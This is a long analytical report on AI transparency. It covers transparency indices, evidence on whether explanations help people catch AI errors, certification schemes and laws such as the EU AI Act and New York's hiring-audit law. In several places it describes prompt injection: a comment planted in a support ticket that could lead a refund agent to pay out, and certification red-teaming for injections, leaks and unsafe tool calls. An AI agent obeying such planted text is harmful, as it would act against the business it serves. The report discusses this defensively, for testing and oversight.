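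Each developer received its draft scores and had a week to start replying. In the first edition, all ten developers replied and eight contested some of their scores. In 2025, developers clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The final mean was 40.7, so almost a quarter of it came from this stage. The chance to reply corrects scorers' mistakes and prompts companies to publish more, but it also favours those that can spare staff to contest their scores.

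Scorers also miss published information. For the six developers that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same sources as the human team. On average, the agent found more than the team on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. The 2023 edition relied on the team's own search, so some companies may have scored low because their documents were hard to find.

### Equal weights

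Each indicator is worth one point, so a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the team wrote for it. The 2025 version has twelve indicators on how the developer acquired its data and three on accountability within the company. Data acquisition therefore counts four times as much.

The effect shows up in the ranking. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, while OpenAI scored 35. But OpenAI, unlike Writer, was one of only four developers that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Writer got all nine points for computing, and OpenAI got none. An energy analyst may prefer Writer's disclosures, but a shop about to let a model handle its money would probably learn more from the risk tests.

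No set of weights would suit both readers. With equal weights, nobody can accuse the team of choosing them to favour a company. The team also publishes the score for each indicator, so the shop can pick out the ten or so that matter to it and ignore the total.

### Three editions

| Edition | Developers | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 | 54 | The team's search of public documents |
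| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 | 85 | Reports from all 14 developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 | 95 | Reports from 7 developers, team search for 6 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI tied for last place in 2025. There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 edition as the current one.

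The mean scores alone do not show that companies became more open in 2024 and more secretive in 2025. The team used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 it asked developers to write their own reports, which could include facts they had never published. Developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise in the mean. This change in method gave readers information they did not have before. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) still scored 11 of the 14 developers below 65.

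The fall in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that companies scored worse than the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports the same fall but notes that the criteria had changed. The team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter.

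The list of companies also changed. Nine developers appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. Five others, averaging about 63, dropped out after 2024, and four newcomers averaged about 22. So roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall comes from the change in companies. The remaining six points combine stricter questions with any real loss of openness, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

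Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company. These scores are also hard to compare, because Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than total scores. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of these in 2025, a loss of information that doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

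### What a point is worth

The index measures whether a company has disclosed something, and a disclosure can be false or useless. IBM puts the cost of building its model at $10 million, and Writer puts its own at $7 million to $8 million. Both companies get the point for disclosing the cost. Wan and colleagues themselves say outsiders would find such costs very difficult to estimate, so the figures are hard to check.

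The team also admits that past editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful. In 2023, a developer could earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires developers to list the abilities they specifically trained for.

One of the new rules has the opposite effect, because a developer that lacks a piece of information can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has it. A developer that trains its model on rented computers might get the point for energy use by naming its cloud provider. This is fair to the developer, and the shop learns whom to ask, but nobody learns how much energy the training used.

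Published test results have a similar weakness. Twelve of the 13 developers reported how capable their models were, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because the questions were in its training data.

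### What the makers of agents publish

The index covers the models and their developers, but the shop's customers deal with an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 widely used, general-purpose agents by the end of 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and demonstrations, without testing the agents.

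Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23, the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Nine developers published results on their agents' capabilities.

A system card is a developer's published account of a system's risks and tests. Only four agents had their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, a buyer gets at best a document about the underlying model, which can't cover the tools and permissions the buyer adds. The card for the model behind the refund agent may report that the model resists harmful requests in conversation, but the shop needs to know whether the agent will pay a refund because of a comment planted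 in a support ticket.

The gaps were largest for business platforms, which let companies assemble agents for their own workflows and are probably where the shop would get its agent. Their developers left 66% of the safety entries without public information, compared with 44% for chat products. These developers often treat safety as a matter of data security and certificates, and leave protective measures to the customer. They also tend to rely on the customer to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default of telling people this, although the lowest IEEE 7001 level for the public requires nothing more.

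A company with an empty entry may still have done testing. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Some companies may have done good work that they didn't disclose, but a buyer can't distinguish them from companies that did none.

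The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The two editions used different criteria to choose agents, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure improved during 2025.

### Does an explanation help people catch errors?

Experiments can test whether people would use the information well if the shop published everything and its agent explained every decision.

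In *Interpreting Interpretability*, from 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use tools that chart how each input affects a model's predictions. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as missing and duplicated values. They then surveyed 197 more data scientists. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, even though the tools were made for data scientists.

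For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see how it calculated prices. People who saw how the simpler model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow its good estimates any more closely. Participants who could see how a model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

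This result matters for IEEE 7001 because the standard's fourth level for users lets them find out what a system would do in a given situation. A customer could learn to predict the refund agent's decisions well without getting any better at spotting the wrong ones.

Later evidence is mostly consistent with these findings. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

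Researchers often summarise such experiments with a measure called *appropriate reliance*, the share of cases in which a person follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice:

appropriate reliance = *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × *O*,

where *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *F* is the share of correct advice that people follow, and *O* is the share of wrong advice that they override. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and an explanation raises *F* from 80% to 85%, while *O* stays at 40%. Appropriate reliance rises from 72% to 76%, but people catch no more errors than before. They have only become more willing to agree with an AI that is usually right.

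*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received advice from an AI that drew on more than one kind of input. Some got a single combined recommendation and others got the advice broken down. Each version came with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and by 3.8 for broken-down advice. But people overrode wrong advice less often with an explanation (37.7% of the time) than without one (40.0%).

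That difference could easily be chance. The reported confidence interval is compatible with an override rate of about 32% to 44% for people who got explanations, so explanations could have had a modest benefit or a modest harm. The study warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. However, breaking the advice down in more detail did make people in this experiment measurably less likely to override it when it was wrong.

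### When explanations do help

Other experiments had the opposite result. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people judge tutors' feedback, reviews earlier work in which explanations that described causes helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Explanations that were too complex, or unclear about the uncertainties, tended to mislead them.

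One plausible reason for the difference is how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 731 people across five studies to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind agreement when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze from scratch. When explanations saved little effort, people agreed with the AI as readily as they did without them.

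The shop's explanations differ in the same way. A customer can check *Your order is 41 days old and our limit is 30* against her receipt in a few seconds, but she can do nothing with *Our system identified an elevated risk profile*, even though a company might consider it more sophisticated. How much users can check is probably a better guide to an explanation's usefulness than how much it tells them.

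*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between faithful, plausible, and useful explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, *plausible* if it makes sense to people, and *useful* if it helps them achieve their goal. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous for the shop, because customers and staff will believe it.

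The timing of explanations may matter as well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that explanations supporting an AI's answer caused over-reliance in earlier work. It proposes giving them only when a person's trust in the AI is low, and giving reasons against the answer when trust is high. In tests with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced misplaced reliance by 38% in the best case. An assistant that has to estimate its user's trust is harder to build than one that always explains its answers.

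### Asking a robot why

Robots raise a more basic problem, because bystanders often don't know what a robot is trying to do. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports an experiment with a small wheeled robot that worked through a fixed set of priorities. Observers watched the robot on video or in person, and some also saw a live diagram of which priority it was acting on. In both settings, the diagram substantially improved people's understanding of the robot's behaviour. In one condition, better understanding went with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", so it didn't dispel every illusion about the robot.

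Two of the three researchers later helped draft IEEE 7001, and the experiment is among the better evidence for the standard's approach. But the diagram showed the plan that the robot's program was following, so it was bound to be accurate, while a language model's account of its own decision is not guaranteed to be accurate. The observers also had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment tested their understanding and not whether they would have trusted the robot too much.

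In a later study, Han, Phillips and Yanco showed 366 people a video of a robot that had been told to hand over a cup just out of its reach. In some versions it did nothing, and in others it looked at the cup, pointed or shook its head. Whichever version they saw, participants agreed that the robot should explain its behaviour. They wanted the explanation at the time, in a short summary, with answers to only a few further questions. This is a good reason to offer a *why* button like the one at level 3 for users, but the apartment experiments suggest that an explanation may not improve people's judgement, even when they want one.

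### Labels that promise trust

A label takes less effort to use than an explanation because people only have to recognise it. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about AI systems with and without a certification label. Labels raised people's trust and their willingness to use the systems in both low-stakes and high-stakes cases, though people wanted labels most when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the system performed.

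The survey measured how much people trusted the systems, not whether the systems deserved that trust. A stronger experiment would put the same label on a good system and a bad one. Suppose the label raised the share of people who accept a refusal from 60% to 70%, both for an agent that is right 95% of the time and for one that is right 70% of the time. People would trust both agents more but be no better at telling them apart.

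Labels can still lead customers to trust the right systems if only good systems get one. Customers then don't need to understand the system, just as people buying a kettle don't need to understand its wiring. But someone else has to have checked it, and the label's reliability depends on how good that check was.

### Who gains from disclosure

The index doesn't measure whether readers understand disclosures, and the experiments mostly test explanations of single decisions, not published reports. A higher score on the index is therefore not evidence that customers understand more. The experiments also give little reason to expect that raising a product from level 2 to level 4 for users would, by itself, help them trust it only when they should.

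In most of these studies, participants had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice, so the results don't show that explanations are useless to customers either. A customer whose refund the agent refused needs to know what to dispute. The shop could test whether a specific reason helps by giving one to half of the refused customers, giving the other half a bare refusal, and counting appeals. The reason helps if it increases appeals more among wrongly refused customers than among those the agent was right to refuse.

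For certifiers and investigators, the argument doesn't depend on customers. In Mohammadi's refund experiment, the judge could find the hidden faults only when it had the record of every step. The METR team could count the agents in the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI had kept their transcripts and messages. Investigators also have days for a case, while participants in these experiments usually had minutes.

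The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread the charts despite their expertise. Those charts were interpretations of a model, however, whereas Mohammadi's judge had a plain record of what the agent did. Experts probably gain more from complete records than from polished explanations, and they need training to use either.

Professional buyers may also use what companies publish. In the 2025 index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product. The comparison covers only 11 companies, and IBM's score accounts for part of the gap.

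Publication can also change what companies do before anyone reads the result. Wan and colleagues report that some developers set up internal processes for preparing their reports after the first two editions. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about that protection by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers described their protections, partly because they were asked to for the index. Such a description gives outside checkers specific claims to test, though it doesn't make a model secure.

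The refund customer can benefit from records she never sees. If she appeals and an investigator traces the refusal to an outdated policy page, the investigator can use the same log to find everyone else the agent refused for that reason, including people who never complained.

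## Certification schemes and laws that require testing or transparency

A company with a low score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index pays no fine and may lose no customers. Certification and law can put more pressure on it, because a large buyer can refuse to sign with an uncertified supplier and a regulator can impose penalties. The shop would gain most from a scheme that both graded a system's transparency and set a date for the next check. The best-known schemes do at most one of these.

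### Seven schemes compared

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, much as ISO 9001 does for quality. ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, classifies the information people may need about an AI system. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies the ethics of AI products. VDE SPEC 90012, from the German engineering association VDE, describes a label like the energy rating on a refrigerator. The Singapore government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with free software, in 2022. UL 4600 is an American safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, certifies AI agents.

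| Scheme | What it covers | Result | Who assesses | How often | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Pass or fail | Certification body | Yearly checks, full audit every three years | The certificate |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Vocabulary only | None | Nobody | Never | Nothing |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Product (a separate certificate covers people) | Pass or fail | Assessor authorised by IEEE | Unclear | The certificate and mark |
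| VDE SPEC 90012 | Product | Grades from A to G | The maker or an outside tester | No set interval | The label, if the maker shows it |
| AI Verify | System and the company's processes | Test report with no pass mark | The company itself, or a tester it hires | The company's choice | Whatever the company publishes |
| UL 4600 | Product | Judgement on a safety argument | The company and an independent assessor | When the product or the evidence changes | Usually nothing |
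| AIUC-1 | AI agent | Pass or fail | AIUC runs tests, an outside auditor decides | Tests every quarter, audit every year | The certificate |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows the shop's customers that it has a procedure for monitoring its AI and follows it. The standard's 38 controls include monitoring in operation and event logs, but an organisation sets its own targets and can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. A shop that decided to check ten refunds a year could pass if its risk assessment supported that number and the auditor accepted the reasoning. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now covers the certifiers. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, includes it with the others.

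ISO/IEC 12792 groups information by whether it concerns a system's surroundings, the system itself, its model or its data. Buyers and suppliers who use it share the same definitions, but it contains no levels, so it can't be used to score a system.

IEEE's CertifAIEd certification covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. According to *AI Ethics Certification*, IEEE's brochure for applicants, an authorised assessor agrees the scope with the company and then draws up an ethics profile of the product. Transparency here is broader than in IEEE 7001. ADMIN's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* reports that the criteria concern the values built into a design and the disclosure of choices made in development and operation. IEEE names Vienna as the first city to earn the mark. It describes the certification as an assessment of ethics governance during design and implementation,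 but a refund agent can change considerably after that phase.

AI Verify combines questions about a company's processes with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. Its publishers don't promise that a system assessed with it is safe or unbiased.

UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. It prescribes no fixed tests, but the company has to choose indicators that would reveal a false assumption in the argument and monitor them after release. If a robotaxi's safety case assumes that the software can tell a side impact from a person under the car, one crash like Cruise's disproves the assumption, and the company has to revise the case. Few of the other schemes connect evidence from use to the original claim so directly, but UL 4600 assigns no grades and doesn't give passengers the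 evidence.

### A label from A to G

VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, comes closest to grading transparency. It rates a product on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Each value, such as transparency, has several criteria. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions, and each question has a ranked set of possible answers, called observables.

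For the refund agent, one indicator might be what a refused customer learns about the reason. The observables might range from *the rule and the facts of her order*, through *a general category such as "not eligible"*, to *nothing*. (This wording is invented.) An assessor picks the one that matches what the agent does. OECD's *AI Trust Standard & Label* stresses that the scheme is not a yes/no checklist. This is its main difference from IEEE 7001, where each level depends on whether a feature is present. Ranked answers let assessors record that an explanation is partly adequate, but also give them more to disagree about.

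The answers then have to be combined into a single letter grade. Suppose the shop's agent gets an A for explaining refusals, an A for disclosing that it is a machine, and a G for documenting its training data, which the shop has never seen. If A is worth 7 points and G is worth 1, the average is 5, or a C. If the worst answer decides, the grade is G. Both rules are defensible, and a customer who saw only the letter couldn't tell which one had been used. VDE's rules are more elaborate. Besides ordinary scored indicators, they include positive and negative "anchor" indicators and some that an assessor can skip. Indicators are combined into criteria, and criteria into values, in separate steps. The rules also cover products made of several systems and partial labels.

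A single letter grade for transparency also fails to distinguish between audiences. The shop's agent could earn the same C with an excellent log for investigators and useless explanations for customers, or the reverse. IEEE 7001 would rate the two separately.

The specification has chapters on the five values and on calculating the grade, but none on renewing it. If the shop's provider replaces the model a month after the assessment, the label doesn't show that the grade describes an older product. An energy label can do without a renewal date because a refrigerator usually keeps the same compressor after it is sold.

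In Germany, VDE offers assessments against MISSION KI, a voluntary standard initiated by the federal ministry for digital affairs (*Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The standard is meant for systems that the law hardly regulates, which probably include the refund agent. According to VDE's *MISSION KI*, companies can run the tests through a digital portal. In August 2026 the German standards body DIN published *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, a specification devoted to transparency alone.

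### Retests every three months

AIUC-1 comes closest to requiring regular tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind it, also insures AI agents. The standard has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, certification requires red teaming every quarter and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls.

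AIUC helps an applicant find and close gaps in its practices, then attacks the applicant's AI agent in production. The testers look for invented answers, harmful output, prompt injections, data leaks and unsafe tool calls. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The audit firm Schellman was the first to qualify as an auditor. BSI, the British standards organisation, advertises the same combination of attacks and audit in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

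This suits the shop better than a certificate for its management or its model, because the testers attack the agent itself, with its own tools and permissions in place. They look for problems such as a comment planted in a support ticket.

A weakness of this arrangement is that AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants meet it and runs the tests. Under the international rules for certifying management systems, a certification body may not certify a system on which it has given advice. The outside auditor provides some separation between advice and certification, but judges the agent partly on tests that AIUC ran. AIUC has a reason to be strict because its insurance business pays when a certified agent does damage, but it also needs customers, which is a reason to be lenient. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AIUC-1 in its registry, STAR, but it also contributed to the standard, so the listing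 isn't an independent endorsement.

A quarter is also a long time for an AI agent. If a fault lasts *d* days, and tests come every 91 days at times unrelated to the fault, the chance that a test falls within it is

*d* / 91, for *d* up to 91.

With quarterly tests, a fault that lasts three weeks has a 23% chance of coinciding with a test, and the testers still have to notice it. Quarterly attacks will find lasting weaknesses, such as a tool with too many permissions, but will miss most faults of the kind that Anthropic had on some of its servers in August 2025. The provider may also swap the model between tests. A buyer shown an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore ask for the date of the last test, the model version, the number of attacks tried and the number that worked.

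### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and some on deployers, the organisations that use them. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists several, including AI used for employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The list would probably not cover the refund agent, but it would cover a program that ranked the shop's job applicants.

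**Logging (Article 12).** A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people spot risks and major changes in the system and monitor its performance in use. The Act specifies the contents only for certain biometric systems, which must log the time of each use, the database searched and the people who checked the match. The provider of the hiring program decides which events are relevant, and Article 12 doesn't mention reasons for decisions. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If an applicant learns after eight months that the program rejected her, the employer may have lawfully deleted the record, unless another law required keeping it.

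**Transparency (Article 13).** The provider must make the system transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. It must give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm, the human oversight it needs, its expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. Article 86 separately gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role. Of the groups that IEEE 7001 distinguishes, the Act mostly serves users and investigators. It sets a minimum level of transparency but doesn't grade systems that exceed it.

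Article 15 of the Act requires systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. "Consistently" here means that performance holds up over time, whereas in the Princeton tests it means that repeated runs agree. Providers must also guard against specific attacks, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act gives no figures, so two providers could declare accuracies of 80% and 95% for similar hiring programs, and both could comply if they could defend the level as appropriate.

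**Monitoring after release (Article 72).** The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so that it can check whether the system still complies. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Article 17, on quality management, also requires the provider to set out the test procedures it will carry out before, during and after development, and how often. The provider must therefore choose its own testing interval.

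A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of the whole system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count, even for a system that keeps learning. This exception is sensible because otherwise every routine update would trigger a new assessment, but it makes the wording of the original plan very important. It doesn't help a provider that rents its model from another company and isn't told about an update.

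Providers do the assessment themselves for most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring programs. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. Public authorities can demand the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them before they took effect. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, stand-alone systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI inside products such as medical devices, machinery and toys from 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. In Europe, the refund agent must therefore already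 tell customers that it is an AI system, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable customer. IEEE 7001 also requires this disclosure at level 1 for the public.

### Standards that are still missing

Words such as "appropriate" are hard to test against. The EU leaves much of the detail to *harmonised standards*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks whether a finished standard reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity* with the articles the standard covers.

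Under the presumption, if the hiring program's provider has followed a harmonised standard on logging, an authority that thinks its logs are inadequate has to show why. Otherwise, the provider has to convince the authority that its own solution meets the law. Standards remain voluntary, but most companies will prefer to have the presumption. The Commission's standardisation request limits the presumption to the requirements that a standard, or part of one, covers.

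By late 2026, one such standard was in place: EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's July announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". A provider can have an excellent management system and still sell an inaccurate program, and the standard creates no presumption that the program's logs or accuracy meet the Act.

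Drafts exist for much of the rest. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list includes European drafts on logging, transparency to deployers, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, data quality and risk management, as well as a draft framework for conformity assessment. The international committee on AI was working on system logging, incident reporting and a series on testing AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, found that all the European standards except EN 18286 were still in development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

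EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the last steps take. In late October 2025 the standards bodies expected to send it out within weeks for *enquiry*, the stage at which national members comment and vote. The Commission referenced it about a year later. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026, so at the same pace it would be ready around spring 2027. A draft that reached enquiry after the end of 2026 would be ready too late for the December 2027 start. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and EN 18286 may have been easier to agree on than tests of accuracy.

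CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that gives companies a standard sooner by skipping the final vote when the enquiry result is positive. The procedure leaves comments for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

People outside the committees also find it hard to see how the standards are made. According to a European Ombudsman document, a group writing a report on the process asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on their AI committee. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had raised the matter with the Commission.

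According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission has not asked for standards on general-purpose models, such as the one behind the refund agent, and points their developers to a code of practice instead. Signing the code may be a practical way to comply, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### Illinois and California

Some American states have narrower rules. Under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, employers that use AI to analyse applicants' recorded video interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Employers that rely solely on the AI analysis to decide whom to interview in person must also report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who are and aren't selected, and the state must analyse the figures for signs of racial bias each year. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in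 force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to give notice when they use it for decisions such as hiring, but it doesn't prescribe a test.

California's privacy regulations require businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk to assess that risk, review the assessment at least every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change. Some businesses must also have a yearly cybersecurity audit, with the first reports due in 2028 for the largest. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending but probably not refunds, must explain its use to people beforehand and describe its logic on request.

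Another Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of the most powerful models. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summaries must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none can comply by stating that.

### What happened in New York

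New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence on whether such mandates work, because it has been enforced since July 2023 and outsiders can count the audits that employers publish. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

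The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool passes 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the pass rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio for women is 0.70. American employment lawyers traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio is unstable when the tool assesses few people. If 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women pass, it is 0.67, and one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination suit under other laws.

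For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these disclosures from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use hiring software, but much of that software may not be the kind the law covers.

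It is impossible to tell from these counts how many employers broke the law. If half of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, the 18 would be 9% of those with a duty to publish. If only 20 used such a tool, 90% complied. An employer that publishes nothing may have no tool, may have a tool that it considers exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The study's title refers to this ambiguity. A one-line statement from every employer on whether it uses a covered tool would have separated the first case from the other two.

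Employers can easily claim the exemption. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that the original proposal included most automated hiring tools, but the final law covers only those that substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer can argue that its recruiters only glance at a tool's score. Many employers also don't record the race and sex of their applicants, which makes the audit difficult.

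This discretion probably affects the published results too. Nearly all the ratios in *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer whose draft audit showed 0.6 could drop the tool, or decide that the law never applied to it, and publish nothing. The public would then see only the good audits. The audits also cover only one kind of bias and don't measure whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Gerchick and colleagues note that some of the auditors don't regard the audits as full evaluations of the tools.

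In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate reviews of the bias audits among the failings.

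The department had relied largely on complaints to find violations, but the law's design made complaints unlikely. A candidate who never learns that a program rejected her has no reason to complain, so employers that disclosed nothing were the least likely to be investigated. The state's auditors found that the department had the most trouble identifying violations by these employers. Penalties start at $500 or less, and each further day of unlawful use can add as much as $1,500.

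Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to stop using the tools even without enforcement. Whether candidates benefited depends on what replaced the tools, since human recruiters can be biased too and nobody audits them every year. Neither the studies nor the state's audit measured whether hiring became fairer.

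Timko and Schmidt report that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If it does, researchers could check the same 391 employers for disclosures again. A much higher count would suggest that poor enforcement explained many of the missing audits in 2024. If the count barely changed, the definition of a covered tool would be the more likely explanation.

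## What a transparency-level standard has to specify

New York's hiring law let employers decide whether their software counted as a covered tool, and few of the employers that researchers checked had published an audit. A law requiring a minimum transparency level could fail in the same way if companies could choose what to grade, how to test it and how long to keep advertising the result, so the standard should specify all three.

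### The case for grading

Grades would give buyers a common way to compare systems. Suppose the shop is choosing between two refund agents whose suppliers both promise "full transparency". If one has reached level 3 for investigators under IEEE 7001 and the other level 1, the shop knows, without reading either supplier's documentation, that only the first keeps a log of decisions in a standard format, provided that both agents were graded consistently.

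Transparency levels would give designers a target while the system is still easy to change. Winfield and colleagues stress that a system is transparent only if someone designs it to be. A team that has to reach level 3 for investigators knows from the start that it needs a logger, whereas an instruction to "be transparent" doesn't specify what to build.

Levels also let a regulator require more transparency from riskier systems. A single pass mark would be too lax for a care robot or too expensive for a music recommender.

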